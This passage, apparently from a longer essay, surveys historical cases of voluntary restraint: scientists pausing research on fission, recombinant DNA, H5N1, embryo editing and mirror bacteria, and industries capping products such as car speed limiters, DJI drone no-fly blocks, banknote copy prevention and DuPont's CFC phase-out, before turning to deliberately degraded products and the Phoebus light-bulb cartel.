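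If that is right, Fermi's figure would have been of little use to the Germans. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted almost the same value from theory. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme and that its scientists did not understand how a bomb would work. They disagree sharply with the historian Mark Walker, who holds that those scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp et al. think Germany's only chance, a slim one, was to start a plutonium bomb project by about mid-1940. That would make Turner's paper a more valuable secret than the carbon figure. But the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported a similar idea to the army in July 1940, so keeping even this secret may have delayed Germany very little.

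### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined together, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he dropped the experiment. But two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists asked for the materials to do the same kind of work. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

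Berg chaired a committee that turned his private decision into a public request. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. They urged caution about a third type, which used DNA from animals. They admitted that they were judging potential risks without evidence of harm, and that their request might prevent some worthwhile experiments. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the method and had the most to gain from using it.

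According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium on recombinant DNA research was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. The first claim is fair, since the fission physicists had stopped publishing but not experimenting. The second is hard to check. No breach is known, but a laboratory that quietly ran a forbidden experiment would not have reported it.

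About 150 scientists from around the world met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. They replaced the moratorium with rules that matched containment to an experiment's estimated risk, which could be minimal, low, moderate or high, and kept a few experiments off limits. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began loosening the rules in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

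The full moratorium therefore lasted about seven months, although *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates it from 1974 to 1976, when the guidelines appeared. Either way, scientists used the time to make the work safer and then resumed it, much as the stone-saw firm's engineers used its delay to invent a dust hood.

Critics thought the scientists were also protecting their independence. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided both to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months from 1976, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. The scientists' restraint was still voluntary, but the wish to keep politicians out helps explain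 why competitors agreed to it, since all of them stood to lose if Congress wrote the rules.

Commercial interests were not yet much of an obstacle to the moratorium in July 1974, when no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, but they soon grew. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and the competition was straining even the looser rules that had replaced the moratorium. One group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said that they destroyed the results and started again.

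### Bird flu that spreads between mammals

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that in December the US government asked the journals Nature and Science to leave out details that might help others repeat the work.

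A month later, on 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The news release reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) cited the need to explain the benefits of the research and "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, and said the scientists had minimised any risk. Unlike Berg's group, who had stopped because they did not know whether their experiments were safe, the flu researchers believed theirs were safe and stopped because other people doubted it.

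In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the pause until authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012) that scientists should resume wherever their own government had approved the work. Canada had demanded the highest level of containment, while advisers in the Netherlands accepted a lower one, and the three thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

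The pause ended on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began (CIDRAP News, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). Fouchier told reporters that all 40 people who had joined the moratorium by then also signed the letter ending it (MDedge, *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*). The pause lasted six times as long as planned, and there is no sign that anyone broke it.

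The scientists gave up about a year of follow-up experiments but kept credit for their earlier work, because both original studies were published in full during the pause, after the government's advisers changed their minds. It is uncertain what the public lost. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that experiments of this kind had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but it found no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

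It is also unclear what anyone learned from the pause. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told CIDRAP News that lifting it was "premature and irresponsible" because there had been no independent assessment of the research's risks and benefits. An editorial in Nature agreed that such an analysis was missing, but said the year had brought better explanations of safety measures and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. The flu pause ended with each country setting its own precautions, whereas Asilomar had produced a graded set that laboratories everywhere could adopt.

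American researchers still had to wait for new funding rules. The public radio station WFDD reported that Fouchier, whose disputed experiments the NIH had funded, restarted with money from another source. In October 2014, after safety lapses at American laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. HHS, the US health department, said existing work under government contracts had to stop, while scientists with grants were asked to pause voluntarily.

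Officials expected the pause in funding for gain-of-function research to last less than a year. It lasted more than three, until the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it that December. The pause was never complete, since NIH director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that his agency had kept funding some experiments of this type throughout. Some scientists wondered whether foreign laboratories without such restrictions would end up doing the work, according to KPBS (2017).

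A government panel approved two bird flu projects in 2018. Officials confirmed the approval only after a reporter found out, two public health experts complained in an article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*. The NIH again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in June 2025, after a White House order.

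Both pauses lasted far longer than anyone had planned, whereas a sceptic would have expected them to collapse early. Few laboratories could do the work, nearly all of them relied on public money, and none had a product to sell. Once the pauses began, those who wanted to resume had to persuade officials who had little to gain from hurrying.

### Editing human embryos

If an edited embryo becomes a child, that child may pass the changes on to its own children. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such edits cheap enough for many laboratories to attempt. In March of that year two groups of scientists published warnings. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined a group that strongly discouraged any attempt to produce a child. The other group went further and called for a halt to research on editing embryos. Its lead author, Edward Lanphier, ran a company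 developing gene-editing treatments whose changes patients would not pass on to their children. His group worried openly that public anger over edited babies would damage that work, so his company had a commercial reason to want restraint.

An international summit in December 2015 took the milder position that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable one day under strict conditions. None of these statements set a date or named anyone to enforce its terms.

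In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child, from another couple, followed in 2019. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against going ahead, but none warned the public.

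The restraint had lasted a little over three years when one scientist broke it. He expected the work to make him famous, and he could do it in private until the children were born. His colleagues could not have learned of it from journals in time, and the few who heard about it directly had no obvious place to report it.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, asked governments to forbid the creation of gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself after public notice and debate. Governments did not adopt the plan jointly, but many had their own restrictions. US law already barred the drug regulator from considering applications to create such babies, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to repeat He Jiankui's experiment,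 Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead. By then, laws were providing much of the restraint that voluntary statements had provided in 2015.

In 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe enough to prevent inherited disease, and another, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims. Preventive said it would not proceed to births unless the research showed they would be safe. In May that year, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. One of them was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body that Lanphier had chaired when he wrote his warning. Again, the companies asking for restraint treated patients and had no plans to sell edited embryos.

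### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. Chemists can make the other form, and some synthetic biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium from it. Mirror-image drugs might last longer in the body because the enzymes that break down ordinary molecules do not fit them, and mirror bacteria could perhaps make these drugs cheaply. Building such a bacterium would also be a remarkable scientific feat.

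In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that it would be too dangerous to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their usual defences. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders not fund attempts. They did not object to making single mirror-image molecules for medicine.

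The signatories included people who had wanted to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received public money to work towards one, and she gave up the project after studying the risks. The group's position is closer to Joy's relinquishment than Asilomar was, because they proposed no date or procedure for starting again, though they left themselves free to reconsider.

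Since then, scientists and officials have agreed only on non-binding advice. Many participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 supported the recommendation against creating mirror life, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. For example, a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

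Nobody has yet had to resist much temptation. The group estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so the work does not yet pass the test of feasibility, and it is unsurprising that nobody has defected. But the sacrifice was also small because the group acted early. Few careers and no companies depended on mirror bacteria in 2024, though more may by 2034.

### How near the money was

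| Case | What scientists held back | Nearest reward when they began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Publication | Scientific credit at once; power and weapons years away | Refused in 1939; from 1940 until the government took over |
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment | First drug eight years away | Seven months, then graded rules |
| H5N1 | Experiments on transmission | Papers and grants; no product | One year |
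| Edited embryos | Pregnancies | Fame at once; no established market | Just over three years to the first known breach |
| Mirror bacteria | Building the organism | At least ten years away | Two years so far |

None of these technologies was earning money when its scientists first held back, so the cases are poor evidence of what a company would do with a finished product and impatient investors. They are better evidence of the effects of competition for credit, which scientists feel just as strongly as companies feel pressure from investors. That competition defeated the first attempt at secrecy in 1939 and probably tempted He Jiankui.

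The scientists who kept their pauses usually depended on someone who could make breaking them difficult or unrewarding. American physicists in 1940 needed journal editors, and flu researchers needed grants and permits. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, needed only a small team, willing couples and a clinic. This suggests that a pause is more secure when scientists must go through a few institutions to get money, materials or recognition. It also shows that voluntary restraint can depend heavily on people, such as editors and funders, who were not asked to give anything up themselves.

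Letters and interviews are good evidence of how such arrangements worked, but less reliable evidence of motives. Joliot gave Szilard two reasons for refusing, and his collaborators remembered several more. The flu researchers wrote their letters to reassure the public, so the letters are unlikely to mention private doubts.

These five histories also can't show how often restraint fails. Historians know about Szilard's rejected 1935 proposal because he later became famous and his papers survived. A student who asks a supervisor to drop a risky experiment and is refused leaves no archive. Quiet successes also go unrecorded, as Berg's abandoned tumour virus experiment might have if he had not gone on to lead a public campaign. The worst gap is in cases like He Jiankui's. The world learned of the twins because he wanted credit, but a private clinic that edited an embryo for a paying couple would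 have strong reasons to keep it secret.

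## Industries that limited what their products could do

Unlike the scientists who paused their research, carmakers have products on sale, and some of their customers pay a great deal for speed. A carmaker that deliberately limits how fast its cars can go seems to be doing what the sceptic says no industry will do. The strength of this counterexample depends on how much speed carmakers actually gave up.

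### German cars and the autobahn

In 1987 BMW brought out a V12 version of its 7 Series saloon, electronically limited to 250 km/h (155 mph). According to Just Auto, a trade news service, the limit defused a political push for speed limits on Germany's autobahns, long stretches of which have none. Mercedes, Audi and others adopted the same cap, but Porsche did not.

The makers gave up little by capping their cars at 250 km/h, because few people ever drive that fast, even in Germany. They also protected the autobahn's reputation, which helps to sell German cars everywhere. Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz's parent company, said at the 2021 Munich motor show that people all over the world think of the autobahn when they think of Germany (Fortune, 2021). A legal limit of 130 km/h, which the Green party wanted, would have harmed the makers much more than their own cap did.

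Anyone with a fast car could check the cap on an empty stretch of autobahn, but it was also easy to remove. The Truth About Cars' *German Speed Limits* (2006) describes independent tuners doing so by reprogramming engine computers. Carmakers then began to make exceptions themselves. European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* explains that Audi, BMW and Lexus wanted to match the fastest models from Mercedes and Porsche, because such cars sell in small numbers but at high margins. By 2019, the limit could often be raised to 260 or 280 km/h, or even beyond 300, with better tyres and other changes, according to Taylor's *Volvo gives itself a speed limit* (2019). A limit that the maker lifts for customers who pay is no longer a performance cap in the strict sense.

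Many ordinary models are still capped at 250 km/h, and the autobahn still has no general speed limit. In October 2021 the three parties forming a new German government ruled one out, and the Greens gave up their pledge of a 130 km/h limit (The Local, *German Autobahns to remain speeders' paradise as parties rule out limits*, 2021). The carmakers' cap may have had little to do with this. DW, the German broadcaster, later reported that more than half of Germans supported a limit, but the Free Democrats, a pro-business party in the coalition, had resisted it. Their resistance explains the missing law more simply than a concession BMW made in the 1980s.

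### Japan's 280 horsepower

From about 1989, Japanese carmakers limited cars sold in Japan to 280 metric horsepower (276 in British and American units). Road deaths there had passed 10,000 a year in 1988, and the usual account is that the carmakers hoped to keep the government from intervening.

In practice the ceiling applied to advertised horsepower. Nissan stated 276 horsepower for its R34 Skyline GT-R, but tests generally found 330 to 340, according to Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?*. Garage Dreams is an enthusiasts' site, and test results vary with equipment and owners' modifications, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the practice was an open secret. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* calls the agreement "comical at best" and mentions a limited-edition Subaru with 296 horsepower. Makers could check the figures in their rivals' brochures,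 but they had little reason to measure the engines because they were all understating their power.

The Japanese makers had restrained their advertising more than their cars, but even that put them at a disadvantage once European and American companies, which were not part of the agreement, were openly selling more power. According to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, Itaru Koeda of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association said in July 2004 that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for the agreement to end. Honda (2004) announced its 300-horsepower Legend on 7 October. The association had already disowned the agreement by then, though enthusiasts remember the Legend as the car that broke it. Other makers quickly raised their horsepower figures too, and the ceiling ended after about 15 years.

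### The motorcycle that lost 10 mph

Suzuki's Hayabusa motorcycle, new in 1999, reached 194 mph (312 km/h) in a magazine test. The best account of what followed is *Speed Bleed* (Edwards, 2000), a column in the American magazine Cycle World. Suzuki's promotional video showed a Hayabusa on the autobahn passing between two cars that were doing 250 km/h, with another 50 km/h in reserve. Some European legislators and environmentalists were furious. In October 1999 BMW officials travelled to Japan and warned that the race for speed might lead to legal limits or a ban on the fastest motorcycles. They proposed a voluntary cap of 300 km/h (186 mph), which would not affect BMW's motorcycles because none came near that speed.

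Japanese and European makers met in Bologna that December. They agreed that by 2001 no standard motorcycle would exceed 299 km/h, and that they would stop competing over top speed in their marketing. They also promised to consider a further reduction, perhaps to the carmakers' 250 km/h, but the limit stayed at 299 km/h.

Kawasaki made a clearer sacrifice under the agreement than any seen in the car caps. It was about to launch the ZX-12R, a 197 mph motorcycle meant to take the title of world's fastest from the Hayabusa. The faster version was finished and speed was its main selling point, but Kawasaki cancelled the press launch, made new engine computers and released the motorcycle 10 mph slower. One Kawasaki official called the result "an embarrassment".

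Edwards expected tuners to reprogram the new computers before long. Some makers have since exceeded the limit. In 2007 the small Italian company MV Agusta named a model the F4 R 312 after the 312 km/h it was supposed to reach. The biggest makers have mostly kept to the cap, and Suzuki's 2021 Hayabusa was still limited to 299 km/h.

### How far to trust the trade press

No maker has published any of these agreements, so the evidence comes mainly from motoring journalists, who contradict each other. Just Auto traces the German cap to a particular BMW in 1987. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* dates it to the 1970s and credits pressure from the Green party, which did not exist until 1980. Thapar's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter* traces it to European Union efforts to cut carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, although the EU dates from 1993. The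 1987 version is the most credible, because it involves a specific car that people can check and because few cars of the 1970s had the electronics for such a limiter. Sources also disagree about the motorcycle limit. autoevolution gives it as 200 mph, while Edwards and the National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa* give 300 km/h (186 mph).

Edwards is a more reliable source than most because he wrote within months of the Bologna meeting and quoted its terms, though he admitted that few people would speak on the record. Specification sheets can show that many cars are limited to the same speed, but not that their makers agreed on it. Goodwood's *Does Volvo's new 112mph speed restriction actually matter?* points out that tyres, insurance and emissions averages can each give a company its own reason for a limit. Companies that do agree have a reason to write nothing down, because competition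 law forbids many agreements between rivals.

The trade press is therefore good evidence of what the products did and when they changed. It is weaker evidence that an agreement existed, unless a maker changes course abruptly and explains why, as Kawasaki did. Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* reports that Kawasaki's American branch admitted the ZX-12R could go faster and that the company had limited it to stay within the proposed cap. Journalists mostly depend on people with a reputation to protect for accounts of motives and of who proposed what.

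### Volvo acts alone

In March 2019 Volvo publicly announced that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph). Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020) confirmed that every new car had the limiter by May 2020. Some versions of the S90 and V90 could previously reach 150 mph (Fortune, 2019). No rival had promised to follow and no law required the change, although German politicians were again debating a limit for the autobahn. A Volvo spokesperson told The Verge that owners would not be able to remove the cap.

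Volvo limited its cars to 112 mph because it wanted nobody to die or be seriously injured in a new Volvo. This helps passengers and also promotes the company's reputation for safety, which is why many people buy its cars. Goodwood, which runs motor-racing events, judged that Volvo had less to lose than other makers because top speed has rarely sold its cars. The limit is also 42 mph above Britain's motorway maximum, so most owners will never notice it.

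Volvo chose its 180 km/h limit to balance safety against buyers' attitudes, according to Auto Express' *Volvo limits new cars to 112mph top speed*. *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* (Mahoney, 2020) mentions pressure from German buyers and a belief that Volvo had considered a lower limit. A 130 km/h limit would probably have been safer, and a much better test of whether a company will disappoint its customers. Later electric models such as the EX90 are also limited to 180 km/h.

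### Drones that refused to fly

The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small drones. In 2013 it began programming its drones to stay away from places such as airports, prisons and government buildings, though no law required this. A drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted zones, warned its pilot when it was near one and would not fly into it (Fortune, 2015). A pilot with official permission to fly in a blocked zone had to apply to DJI, wait for someone to review the request and then install an unlocking licence.

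DJI started replacing the block with a warning in parts of Europe in January 2024. On 13 January 2025 it did the same in the United States (DJI, 2025), where pilots can now dismiss the warning and fly on. That November it extended the policy to the rest of the world.

DJI gave its reasons in a second statement. Aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for where a drone flies, and in more than a decade they had not made blocking compulsory. They had chosen other tools, mainly Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifier, much like a number plate. Pilots who got instant approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to wait for DJI, and a delay could hold up emergency services. DJI's maps also did not always match the FAA's. The company added that the system had always been meant to educate pilots and never to enforce rules, which is hard to reconcile with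 a system that kept drones out of restricted zones.

The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* quotes critics of the change, including Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy. The change also came at a bad time, days after a DJI drone damaged a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The Verge noted that the drone weighed less than 250 grams and so may not have needed Remote ID, which left the FBI to find the pilot by other means. That weakens DJI's main argument, at least for its lightest models. But the collision happened before DJI dropped the block, so it isn't evidence that the block prevents such accidents.

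Some observers suspected retaliation, because the US government was moving to restrict Chinese drones. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* called this unclear. DJI denied any political motive, and it had started the change in Europe a year earlier, which supports the denial.

Competition is a weak explanation for the change, because no rival was in a position to force it. Estimates of DJI's market share range from about 70%, in ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*, to 90%, in Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. The block annoyed professional customers, and regulators had shown that they would manage without it. Ricci (2022), in a law journal, had urged the FAA to make such blocking universal, either by regulation or through an industry consortium. If the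 FAA had been preparing to do so, DJI would have had a good reason to keep its own version.

### Copiers that refuse money

Adobe Photoshop is likely to show an error message when someone tries to open a good scan of a modern banknote, and many copiers and printers also block copying of banknotes. Central banks began studying the threat from colour copiers in the early 1990s. In May 2000, the central bank governors of the G10 group of rich countries approved work on a system to stop counterfeiting with home computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed the system, says that leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily.

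Central banks hide a digital watermark in the artwork of banknotes. Software in copiers and image-editing programs looks for the watermark and will not process the image if it finds one. The central banks supply the code to manufacturers and software companies free of charge. Photoshop has contained it since October 2003, and Adobe was not the first company to use it, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). A Federal Reserve spokeswoman would not say how many other companies used it, because the agreements were confidential.

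The restriction has now lasted more than 20 years. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *About CBCDG* lists 36 member institutions, and Currency News reported that the company supplying the watermark has a contract until the end of 2029. The restriction occasionally blocks artists and teachers who have an innocent use for a picture of money. But a copier maker that dropped it would attract few new customers other than forgers, whose business no company can openly seek. It would also anger central banks and perhaps the police, and anyone could discover the change by trying to copy a banknote.

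Unlike a firm in the release game, a manufacturer would probably earn less by selling a machine that could copy money than by refusing to, so the agreement doesn't need penalties to hold. The benefits go mostly to people outside the agreement, such as shopkeepers, who are not reimbursed for forged notes they accept, according to the group's website.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American company, had much more to lose because it made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics factories. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont's chairman responded in newspaper advertisements, promising that if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting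 ozone, the company was "prepared to stop production of these compounds" (quoted in Smith, 1998).

DuPont lobbied against regulation of CFCs. It asked politicians to wait two or three years for better science and warned of damage to an industry with 200,000 jobs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Some of its customers acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large companies followed before the United States banned most such uses in 1978. Shoppers were worried about CFCs, and these companies could use other propellants. When the government proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry group to resist them. The threat of regulation soon faded, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

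British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont supported a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide, and said it could introduce substitutes in about five years if the market or the law provided an incentive. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to cut CFC production by half over roughly a decade.

In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). Less than two weeks later an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. According to the same article, the company gave no end date, though an executive later named the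 turn of the century.

Heckert said afterwards that DuPont had acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and the speed of the reversal supports this. But the promise was already 13 years old, a treaty required half of the reduction, and Congress was considering more. CFCs brought in $600 million a year, only about 2% of DuPont's sales. Smith found that the company was still making them in 1995, partly because the US government had asked it to.

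#### Did DuPont already have a substitute?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs, which had become a barely profitable commodity that too many factories could make. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few big companies had the skill to produce them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. In 1988 a DuPont vice-president also urged the company to announce quickly that it would stop making CFCs, because a rival might otherwise quit first and get the credit. Competition can evidently push companies towards restraint when the first to hold back is rewarded.

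By the late 1970s chemists had a list of possible substitutes for CFCs, but DuPont thought they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need another ten years of research. The breakthroughs that made them practical started in early 1988, after governments had agreed on the cuts. In a reply published by Grist (2011), Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, called it simply wrong to claim, as a popular account does, that the treaty was easy because substitutes were ready. He traced the rumour of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews at ICI, DuPont's British rival. James Maxwell also co-wrote that paper, but the argument he made with Briscoe in 1997 does not depend on the rumour, because DuPont could have expected to win a race for substitutes before it had developed one.

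Research records support Parson's account of the timing. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol increased scientific work and invention on substitutes. The 2021 working paper compared these substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone, and found that patents rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% after the agreement. DuPont's spending is also consistent with that account. The company committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its earlier investment is less clear, since Falkner gives about $70 million for the late 1970s while Smith gives $3–4 million a year.

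The two accounts are compatible if DuPont knew which chemicals might work, did not yet know how to make them cheaply, and expected to do well if the law forced everyone to switch. If so, the case supports Drago's point that people can create a substitute on purpose. It is poor evidence for purely voluntary restraint, because DuPont's promise alone did not end production, and the company stopped resisting limits only when it expected them to bind its competitors too.

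### Why some caps last

The restrictions that lasted blocked things few buyers needed to do, such as copying a banknote or driving a Volvo at 200 km/h. When a small group of customers badly wanted the missing capability, as with the fastest German cars, makers found a way to sell it to them.

Restraint was also easier because there were few makers and anyone could see a breach. About half a dozen large companies could settle the motorcycle limit in one meeting, and magazines tested every new model for free. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which quick detection makes restraint easier to sustain. But the Japanese carmakers show that rivals may check only what is easy to see, which in their case was the advertised power. Their agreement also left out foreign companies, whose cars eventually made it look absurd.

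A credible threat of law seems to matter most when limiting a product requires a company to give up something valuable. Kawasaki gave up its speed record because the alternative might have been a ban, and DuPont acted when it expected strict rules whatever it did. DJI had few serious rivals and its customers could easily see whether the block was working, yet it dropped the block once regulators had settled on other methods. Volvo and the copier makers needed little threat because they were giving up so little.

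These conditions are better treated as a guess about what helps than as a rule, because they come from a few famous cases and journalists rarely write about caps that companies considered and rejected. The cases do show that industries sometimes make their products less effective. In none of them did a company permanently remove something most of its customers wanted without a law or a substitute in prospect.

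## Products made worse for profit, and the law on agreeing to hold back

Companies often make products worse without any legal pressure, because it earns them more money. In May 1990 IBM introduced the LaserPrinter E, a cheaper version of its LaserPrinter that printed 5 pages a minute instead of 10. The two machines had almost the same parts, but IBM had spent money to slow the E down by putting instructions in its controller that made it pause.

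In 1991 Intel sold its 486DX processor for $588 and the 486SX for $333. The SX was at first a complete DX on which Intel had disabled the unit that does fast arithmetic with decimals, so the cheaper chip cost slightly more to make. *Damaged Goods*, a 1996 paper by the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes this and other cases. Some accounts hold that Intel used chips whose arithmetic unit was already faulty, which would have avoided waste. But the upgrade Intel offered, the 487SX, is hard to explain that way, because it was a second complete processor that took over from the first. IBM's 1991 announcement of the upgrade described it as having all the capabilities of the 486SX plus the missing arithmetic.

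### Why a worse version can pay

Suppose a printer maker has two possible customers, a busy office and a student. The table shows the most each would pay and what each printer costs to make.

| | Fast printer | Slow printer |
|---|---|---|
| Office would pay | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Student would pay | $900 | $800 |
| Cost to make | $300 | $320 |

If the maker sells only the fast printer, its most profitable price is $2,000. The office buys one, the student goes without, and the maker earns $1,700. At $900 both would buy, but the maker would earn only $600 on each.

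Now the maker adds the slow printer at $800, and the student buys it. The office values the slow printer at $1,000, so it would gain $200 by buying that one instead. To keep the office from switching, the maker has to lower the price of the fast printer to $1,800. It then earns $1,500 from the office and $480 from the student, or $1,980 in total. That is $280 more than before, even though the slow printer costs more to make.

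This works because slow printing bothers the office far more than the student. If the office were willing to pay $1,600 for the slow printer, the maker would have to sell the fast one for $1,200 and would earn less than by selling only the fast one.

Nobody loses in this example, and Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can benefit the maker and its customers. It can also hurt customers. Suppose the student would pay $1,300 for the fast printer and $1,200 for the slow one. A maker with only the fast printer would sell it to both customers for $1,300. By adding the slow one, it can charge the office $2,000 for the fast printer and the student $1,200 for the slow one. The office then pays $700 more, and the student pays $100 less for a printer worth $100 less to them.

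Damaged goods show that some companies willingly make a product less effective, but they aren't evidence of restraint, because the full version is still for sale. Tesla, for instance, used to sell some cars with part of the battery locked by software, and owners could pay to unlock it. In 2017 it temporarily unlocked the full battery for owners fleeing a hurricane in Florida.

The strategy also needs some protection from competition. A rival selling an equally fast printer for $700 would win both customers. Companies without that protection can try to create it by agreeing with their rivals to hold back.

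### The thousand-hour light bulb

In December 1924 the world's leading light bulb makers formed a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete. Its members included Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, and America's General Electric took part through foreign affiliates. The cartel, named Phoebus after the Swiss company that administered it, divided up markets and set sales quotas. It also told its members to make household bulbs that lasted 1,000 hours, though many already lasted 1,500 to 2,000.

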